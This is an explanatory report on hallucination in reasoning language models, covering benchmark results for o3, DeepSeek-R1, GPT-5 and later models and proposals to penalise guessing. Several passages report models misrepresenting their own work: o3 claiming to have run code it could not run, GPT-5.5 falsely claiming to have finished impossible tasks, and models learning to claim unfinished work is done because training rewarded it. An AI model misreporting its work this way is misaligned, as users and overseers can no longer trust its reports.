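In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, and reported that it gave wrong answers to about twice as many questions about people as o1, an earlier reasoning model. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January, also did worse than an older DeepSeek model on a test of how faithfully models summarise articles. Researchers then studied whether reasoning caused the errors. They found that rewarding a model only for right answers can teach it to stop abstaining, but also that a model often makes fewer errors when it reasons first than when it answers straight away.

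### What developers scale when they train a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly uses maths, logic and coding problems, because a program can check the answers and reward the right ones.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this training. In the full version, which DeepSeek used for R1, the model first learns to imitate worked examples of long reasoning and then is trained with reinforcement learning. Some developers skip the examples and use reinforcement learning alone. Others use only imitation, usually through distillation, in which a small model learns from reasoning that a stronger one has written.

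With reasoning models, developers are scaling the computation they spend on reinforcement learning and the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. The early predictions were about scaling parameters and pretraining text. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the two models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. A bad result for R1 therefore can't refute the claim that larger models would hallucinate less. It is more relevant to the claim that further training would solve the problem, although Ilya Sutskever, who made that claim in 2023, meant training on human feedback rather than on maths problems.

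Training models to reason could plausibly have reduced wrong answers. According to OpenAI (2025), it teaches models to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", and a model that recognises a mistake can correct it or decline to answer.

### OpenAI's results for o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on its safety tests, includes results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives percentages. OpenAI reported the "correct" and "hallucination rate" rows, and the other rows are calculated from them.

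| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PersonQA** | | | |
| Correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Abstained (calculated) | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong share of attempts (calculated) | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| **SimpleQA** | | | |
| Correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| Abstained (calculated) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong share of attempts (calculated) | 48 | 51 | 80 |

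The calculated rows assume that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. This is probably right, although it isn't stated in the card, which describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both figures were shares of attempts, they should add up to about 100%, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63%. OpenAI also used shares of all questions when it published similar SimpleQA figures for o4-mini later that year.

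If the accuracy and hallucination rates OpenAI reported for PersonQA are both shares of all questions, o3 attempted 29 more of every 100 questions than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones. This fits the figures well but doesn't explain why o3 attempts more. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause.

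Extra attempts account for only part of the increase in wrong answers. o1 was wrong on 25% of the questions it attempted. At that error rate, o3, which attempted 92% of the questions, would have answered about 23% of all questions wrongly. It actually answered 33% wrongly. So about 7 of the 17 additional points come from answering more often, and about 10 come from its answers being less reliable. Some loss of reliability is expected, because the questions o1 declined were probably harder than the ones it answered.

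OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse on PersonQA because smaller models have less knowledge of the world, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The table also includes only reasoning models. It shows that a newer one gave more wrong answers than an older one, but not whether reasoning caused the increase.

Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result was interesting enough to justify dozens of headlines. The version of the card he quoted on 21 April gave only the PersonQA results. The later version adds results for SimpleQA, on which OpenAI describes the effect as minor.

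Tests like these miss false claims that a model makes about its own work. Transluce, a research lab that tested o3 before its release, reported that the model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. One user later complained that o3 read some documents in 36 seconds but claimed to have needed a whole weekend. A person given the same job could truthfully say such things, so the model may be imitating how people describe their work. If so, these claims resemble imitative falsehoods, except that they are about the model itself.

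### DeepSeek-R1 added details that were mostly true

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publicly ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles. It counts a summary as hallucinated if its own detector, HHEM, classifies the summary as unsupported by the article. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3.

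Vectara also had pairs of other language models judge the summaries. It made the same comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. The table gives the percentage of summaries counted as hallucinated.

| Judge | V3 | R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's detector | 3.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
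| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

R1 did worse than V3 with every judge Vectara used, but the gap was about ten points with Vectara's own detector and little more than one point with the others. Which OpenAI model did better depended on the judge. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

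A second post, Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, explains much of the disagreement. Five people read 50 pairs of summaries in which the detector had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found unsupported claims in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But they classed 33 of the 46 as "benign", meaning that general knowledge or common sense supported the addition. For example, one article said police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that the plants were cannabis.

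Without the benign cases, R1 had 13 hallucinated summaries and V3 had 12. The sample is small, and Vectara chose it to contain disagreements, so these numbers are not overall error rates. Still, they suggest that most of what R1 added was true. Such additions are unfaithful to the article but not false, so they don't count against the predictions. The simpler language-model judges did not flag most of them, which is probably why their results for R1 and V3 differed so little.

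Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning caused the problem. It copied R1's chain of thought into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. It fell to 1.5% when Vectara told V3 to think step by step without R1's reasoning. Vectara suspected instead that something in R1's training made it too prone to add information, but had no direct evidence.

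The gap between reasoning and ordinary models varied a lot across other pairs in the same ranking. An experimental reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 1.8%, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary version. A preview of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported that the closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google hallucinated least. Reasoning models can evidently avoid a large loss of faithfulness.

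Vectara later replaced its 1,000 articles with over 7,700 longer and more difficult ones. The new prompt tells models to use only the passage. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. According to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), Vectara's ranking in May 2026 had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

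These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones because the articles are harder, but they show that some of the strongest models still add material when told not to. One possible reason is that a model with more knowledge has more to add, though Vectara doesn't report how many of the additions were true. Vectara also detects additions with its own product, although its researchers have acknowledged problems with automatic judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) cites limitations in existing methods and introduces a judge that learns from examples labelled by people.

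### Rewards that never pay for abstaining

One proposed cause is the reward used in reinforcement learning. If a model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, which always gets 0. Ordinary maths training also contains only problems that have an answer, so declining to answer is never correct.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this directly. They took four small open models and trained them by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by versions that cannot be solved. In these versions, a key condition was missing or the conditions contradicted each other, for example. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model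 didn't know the answer. The reward was:

- 1 for a correct answer to a problem that can be solved
- 1 for "I don't know" on a problem that can't
- 0 for anything else

In one problem, someone has written consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The problem leaves out a key condition, so many answers are possible. A model with the standard training assumed there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model, trained with some unsolvable problems, worked out that there was not enough information and answered that it didn't know.

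The table gives percentages, with the result of standard training before each arrow and the result of the mixed training after it.

| | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Declined unanswerable word problems | Correct on MATH-500 | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 94 | 1 → 81 | 70 → 70 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 → 99 | 8 → 85 | 72 → 72 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 → 70 | 0 → 79 | 43 → 40 | 15 → 12 |
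| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 → 35 | 0 → 4 | 70 → 70 | 57 → 47 |

Standard training had reduced how often the models declined to answer, in some cases by more than 80%. Changing a tenth of the problems restored the refusals in three of the four models, but the smallest still answered nearly every unanswerable maths problem. The change also lowered accuracy by a few points on most of the solvable problems and by up to ten on AMC 2023, a set of only 40 competition questions.

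This is the best evidence that the choice of problems and rewards can make models abstain less, because Shi and colleagues changed little else. It fits o3's behaviour on PersonQA, although OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for o3. It also fits two earlier studies, cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), in which reasoning models had more trouble than other models declining unanswerable questions.

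The improvement on factual questions is less convincing than it looks because the evaluation used questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Learning to decline those is easier than learning to decline a question about a real person's birthday, which has an answer the model may or may not have learned. All the solvable problems in the evaluation came from maths and physics, so the results don't show whether the mixed training also made the models refuse factual questions they could have answered.

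### Higher accuracy can hide more false answers

Yao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the full version of reasoning training. They compared reasoning models with the models they came from, or with close relatives, on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models with the full training scored higher than their counterparts on both tests. R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA, while V3 scored 23.8% and 76.8%.

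Models trained by reinforcement learning alone did much worse. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero got 15.5% of TriviaQA questions right, compared with 45.4% for the model it started from. All five distilled models had lower average scores than their starting models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

Yao and colleagues connect these losses with two faults in the chain of thought. A model may repeat a flawed idea in different words, or give a final answer that doesn't match its reasoning. They also found that models without the full training were poorly calibrated, and that their internal states carried less information about whether an answer was right, which would make it harder for them to abstain at the right times.

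But Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was also more accurate than o1, although it gave more wrong answers on both of the company's tests. The study shows that the full training can help a model produce facts it has learned, but not that the training reduces hallucination.

### Longer answers with more claims

OpenAI said o3 gave more wrong answers because it makes more claims. Long answers can test this explanation because a model can choose how much detail to include. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with V3 and Qwen2.5-32B respectively on six sets of questions that call for long answers. On all six, the share of claims that were true was lower for each reasoning model than for its counterpart, by more than ten percentage points on average.

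QwQ-32B fits OpenAI's explanation, because it gave more detail than its counterpart and its average precision, the share of claims that were true, fell from 51.4% to 38.3%. But R1 gave less detail than V3, and a higher share of its claims were still false. Making more claims may explain some errors in some models, but it can't be the whole cause.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, including several distilled ones, on TruthfulQA and two other tests. The researchers examined 200 errors by hand and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. Vectara found that R1's chain of thought did not harm V3's summaries, but the different tasks may explain the different results. A summary needs only what is in the article, while a model answering a closed-book question has to supply the facts itself, and one invented fact early in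 its reasoning can make everything that follows wrong.

R1 was more accurate than V3 on short questions but less accurate in long answers. Nobody has fully explained this. One possibility is that R1 uses its whole chain of thought to find a single fact when it answers a short question, but uses very little of it on each claim in a long answer.

### Whether more reasoning leads to more errors

If reasoning leads models to false answers, more reasoning should produce more false answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tests this by varying how long 14 reasoning models spend on closed-book questions. The questions come from SimpleQA, which contains typical search queries, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

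Longer reasoning rarely improved accuracy and often increased the share of all questions that models answered incorrectly. On SimpleQA, that share rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell for two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of R1.

Almost all of the change in wrong answers came from how often the models attempted an answer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had previously declined. When Grok-3 mini reasoned for longer, 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions rather than right answers. Part of the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash was that, on a small token budget, it sometimes declined because it ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning.

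Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b. In one chain of thought, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about checking his CV, which it could not do. It finally wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, but its answer was wrong.

They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through long reasoning chains on average, compared with 46% for short ones. This is weak evidence of bias. The long chains were more than eight times as long, so 17% of a long chain is roughly three times as many tokens as 46% of a short one, and the model had probably reasoned for longer before it first mentioned the wrong answer. The invented supporting details are stronger evidence, although they come from the chains of a single model.

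*PhantomBench* (2026) tests how models respond to things that do not exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more often on it than models without reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. That comparison is less certain because the model often hit its output limit at the medium and high settings. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when a question was directly about whether something existed, but they did worse on the other types of prompt.

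There is a theoretical reason why more reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Let A be the right answer to a question, R the model's final response and M the trained model. If the model uses no outside source, then:

information about A in R ≤ information about A in M

Reasoning can bring out what the model learned in training, but it can't add to it. Zhao and colleagues derive a lower limit on the share of questions that the model fails to answer correctly, counting abstentions as failures:

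failure rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Here I is the information the trained model contains about the answer, and m is the number of equally likely answers. For a birthday that the model never saw, I is zero and m is 365, so the failure rate is at least 88% however long the model reasons. (A pure guess would fail 99.7% of the time, so the limit is loose.) Abstaining also counts as a failure in this formula, and whether the model abstains or gives a wrong answer depends on its training.

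### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Comparing short with long reasoning doesn't show whether a model would do better without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models both without reasoning and with a small amount of it. The table gives their SimpleQA results in percent, without reasoning before each arrow and with it after. The last column is calculated from the other two.

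| | Correct | Wrong share of all questions | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 92 → 91 |

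With reasoning, four of the six models answered a smaller share of all questions wrong. GPT-5 improved the most, doubling its right answers while giving fewer wrong ones. The two Qwen models got no more questions right but declined to answer more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more wrong answers because it declined only about 30% of the questions with reasoning, compared with 58% without it. When it did answer, it was about as reliable with reasoning as without.

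These results count strongly against the idea that writing out a chain of thought makes a model hallucinate. They don't rule out the training as a cause, because each model had already been through it when Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning off. A model could lose its habit of abstaining during reinforcement learning and still benefit from reasoning before each answer. Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests that training with standard rewards does reduce abstention, and the results for GPT-5 show that reasoning before answering can help.

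The researchers also had five models answer each question 15 times and kept the majority answer. All five gave fewer wrong answers than when they answered once. Most of the improvement again came from abstaining, and most models' accuracy barely changed. But the result shows that a model's repeated answers contain some information about which answers are unreliable that a single answer doesn't reveal.

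Longer reasoning helped most when the model could look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of all questions it answered wrongly from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens but got no more questions right, and it gave wrong answers to over 10% more of them.

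## August 2025 to November 2026: training and grading models to admit ignorance

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after o3, and reported that it made far fewer factual errors. In September its researchers argued that models keep guessing because most tests reward a guess, and proposed deducting points for wrong answers. In November Artificial Analysis launched a ranking that deducts points for them. At launch the leading model got 36 of every 100 questions right and 31 wrong. A year later the leader got about 59 right and 5 wrong, on a revised set of questions.

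### GPT-5 compared with earlier models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) compares GPT-5 with two earlier models on typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search switched on. GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. Because these are relative reductions, readers can't work out from them how many responses still contain errors. The measure also counts a response with one error the same as a response with ten.

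OpenAI also ran tests without search, reported in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). The models answered open-ended questions from two public collections, LongFact and FActScore, and a language model with web access checked their claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that were false.

| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
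| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.0 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 23.5 |
| o4-mini | 3.0 | 8.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10.9 |

The size of GPT-5's improvement depends heavily on which older model it is compared with. It made far fewer errors than o3, but on LongFact it only matched GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Much of the gain over o3 therefore reversed an increase in errors among OpenAI's reasoning models. On FActScore, however, GPT-5's error rate was less than half of GPT-4.1's.

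On FActScore, each larger version of GPT-5 did better than the next smaller one. But even the smallest, GPT-5 nano, had less than a third of o3's error rate, so the gap between the two generations was larger than the gaps between sizes of GPT-5.

The improvement was much smaller on short questions. Without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 51% for o3, a reduction of about a fifth. This is probably because a model writing a long answer can leave out a detail it is unsure of, whereas on SimpleQA it must either give the one fact requested or decline to answer. Gpt-5-thinking declined only about 5% of the time.

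GPT-5 did better when the missing information was easier to notice. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models can learn to be overconfident, or to claim they have finished a task when they haven't, because this earned a high reward during training.

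OpenAI made all these measurements itself, but an independent test in Arabic supports the comparison with o3. *HalluScore* (2026) tested a range of models on difficult questions chosen to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25%, and o3 was one of three models above 80%.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested models on expert-written legal questions, some about the EU's data protection regulation, and gave them retrieved legal texts to work from. GPT-5 hallucinated about as often as GPT-4 overall, and slightly more often on several measures. Its errors were less severe, because fewer of its claims directly contradicted the evidence. Many of the systems also accepted false assumptions in the questions. GPT-5's gains in recalling facts evidently did not fully carry over to answering from documents.

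### Why most tests reward guessing

The second half of "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a September 2025 OpenAI paper by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, covers what happens after pretraining. Post-training should teach a model to stop stating things it hasn't learned. The paper argues that this has only partly worked because developers judge their models by tests on which admitting ignorance never improves the score.

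Most tests share a flaw with the right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning. They give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 questions about unfamiliar people's birthdays, a model that always guesses will get about 3 right and state about 997 falsehoods, yet rank above a model that always declines to answer.

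Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, and under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

They conclude that adding more tests of hallucination will not be enough, because guessing raises a model's score on nearly all other tests. They contrast this with the habit some models have of opening every answer with "Certainly", which a developer can remove with a single test because no other test rewards the word.

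The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it concerns a test-taker who wants the highest score. It does not prove that developers train their models to get the highest score, and OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The best support for the mechanism is Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which rewarding models only for right answers during training nearly eliminated abstention. But that experiment changed the training reward, not a public leaderboard. There is also evidence that a developer can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer about half of SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor.

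### Deducting points for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score of answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. With this penalty, answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold.

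| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 3 points. The paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% confident can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. A model that is 70% confident can expect to lose 0.2 points, so it should decline to answer.

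Exams for people have long used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several national exams in India. The first of two additions by Kalai and colleagues is that the question should state the threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess how much caution the examiner wants, and no single model can be best for every examiner. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the number it is given. The researchers call this behavioural calibration, and an evaluator can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds.

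"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes penalizing wrong answers in the main tests that developers already compete on. On SimpleQA, deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini, which answers slightly more questions correctly. Deducting a full point would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so both would rank below a model that declined every question.

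### Objections to the proposal

The penalty only works as intended if a model can accurately estimate its confidence. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time will still answer when the threshold is 75%. The test would penalize its wrong answers, which gives its developer a reason to improve it but no method for doing so. OpenAI found in 2023 that post-training made GPT-4's confidence less reliable.

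A confidence threshold also allows some errors. If the threshold is 75%, a perfectly calibrated model will answer questions at 76% confidence and get 24% of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm a mistake does, but they consider that impractical because the harm differs between uses and between groups of users.

Artificial Analysis agrees with penalties for factual questions but sees coding differently, because a programmer who wants a new feature may find even an attempt that might not work useful. Kalai and colleagues had named SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software fixes work, as a good place to introduce the penalty. The difference seems to be how easily someone can check the answer. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who reads an invented birthday usually has no sign that it is wrong. If that explains the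 difference, the case for a penalty is weaker for tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably.

The scheme also divides responses into right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues admit is crude. "Some time in autumn" is a useful and honest answer to a question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for an exact date might give it no points. A bad medical error and a slightly wrong date would lose the same number of points. The researchers warn that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong marking, guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance when a search finds nothing useful.

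### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is the largest trial of a penalty for wrong answers covered here, though it doesn't follow the proposal exactly. Its net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The instructions tell the model that saying it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly, but they don't mention the penalty.

Artificial Analysis used GPT-5 to write the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, medicine, finance and programming. It tested them on models from several companies and kept the questions that were difficult enough. Models must answer without search. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8; "25" is graded as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

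A Google language model grades the answers. If a model says it doesn't know the answer and then names two possibilities, the grader counts that as declining to answer, so the model can hedge without losing a point. The grading is otherwise strict. If the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" is marked wrong.

Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions, so the error rates are much higher than users would see with ordinary ones. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British. Artificial Analysis also acknowledges that questions written by GPT-5 might favour models from the same family.

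### From November 2025 to April 2026

When the test came out, three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with a net score of 13, bringing the number of models above zero to four out of 40, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was by far the most accurate model, but it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, rather than admitting it didn't know.

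The table shows the leaders and some other models. The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct responses that were wrong. The last column and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score | Wrong share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | about −6 | 22 |
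| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 81 | about −10 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 88 | 13 | 40 |
| **April 2026** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46 | 36 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 55 | 50 | 33 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 86 | 20 | 37 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Accuracy hardly changed. By April Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%, about the same as the newer model's. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have come from declining questions that Gemini 3 Pro would have answered wrongly. This is good evidence that a developer can remove a large share of false answers without adding knowledge.

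By contrast, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.5, rarely declined to answer. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, this put it third on the net score in April 2026, even though it was the most accurate model on the test. Out of every hundred questions, it got about 11 more right and 17 more wrong than Claude Opus 4.7. Its published hallucination rate, 85.5%, is for its second-highest reasoning setting, but the net score and accuracy at the highest setting imply almost the same rate. That rate was higher than GPT-5's, seven months after OpenAI's researchers had explained why models should abstain more.

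Training a model to admit failure evidently doesn't guarantee that its successors will do the same. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### Larger models know more but don't guess less

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing separately, so it can show which of them improves with model size. Artificial Analysis plotted the results of open-weight models, which anyone can download, against their parameter counts. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, and size predicted the net score poorly.

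Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, which has a trillion, because it guessed less and had a hallucination rate of 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, did better than other models of its size and some larger ones. The companies behind most of the leading models don't disclose parameter counts, but Grok 4 fits the pattern of larger models being more accurate. Elon Musk has said it has 3 trillion parameters, and it was the most accurate model when the test launched.

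Larger models can still give fewer false answers, even if they guess just as readily, because they can answer more questions correctly. But size alone doesn't change what a model does with a question it can't answer.

The models in these plots also differ in age and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A model's developer may have trained it to abstain or rewarded it for guessing, and either choice could hide a modest effect of size.

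### The position in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, so the figures aren't comparable with those from April. The best net score still rose from 33 on the old version to 54 on the new one, an increase that removing easy questions can't explain.

On 1 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the net score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

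Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Excluding those, about 7% of its answers were wrong. Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Argon was not in the top three on the net score, so its accuracy must have been below about 49%. It had the lowest hallucination rate, and it answered far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but far more than MiniCPM5-1B, the tiny model that had led the same ranking in August by declining almost every question.

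Which of the two leading models is better depends on the penalty. This table applies Kalai and colleagues' formula to their results.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 75% | 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone who can check every answer and wants as many right ones as possible. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half a point. But the models took the test with the same instructions throughout, and either might have declined to answer more often if the question had stated a 90% confidence threshold.

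Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon came first only on the net score, which also counts right answers. The article took the score of 54 to mean that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. They do fail to recall a lot, but Carbon lost most of the other 46 points by not answering questions. Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, whereas Artificial Analysis found that Carbon had the higher hallucination rate, possibly because the two companies measured different things.

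Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private. The published questions don't seem to have distorted the ranking. Models trained on them should score higher on them than on the private ones, but across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions.

The main scoreboards also appear to be changing, as Kalai and colleagues had asked. By April 2026 AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. In the company's test of legal work, a document now gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. These changes affect one company's rankings, and developers still advertise their results on many tests that don't penalise wrong answers.

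### Error rates when the deadlines passed

The time Sam Altman estimated in June 2023 ran out between December 2024 and June 2025. Mustafa Suleyman's "by 2025" deadline passed at the start of 2025 if read strictly, or at the end of the year if read generously. The table gives error rates, in percent, for models available in each period. It does not show how far the rates had fallen since 2023.

| Test | December 2024 to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
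|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA without search, wrong share of all questions | 44 (o1), 51 (o3) | 40 (gpt-5-thinking) |
| SimpleQA with search, wrong share of all questions | | at most 5 (gpt-5-thinking) |
| LongFact on objects, false share of claims | 1 (GPT-4.1), 7 (o3) | 1 (GPT-5) |
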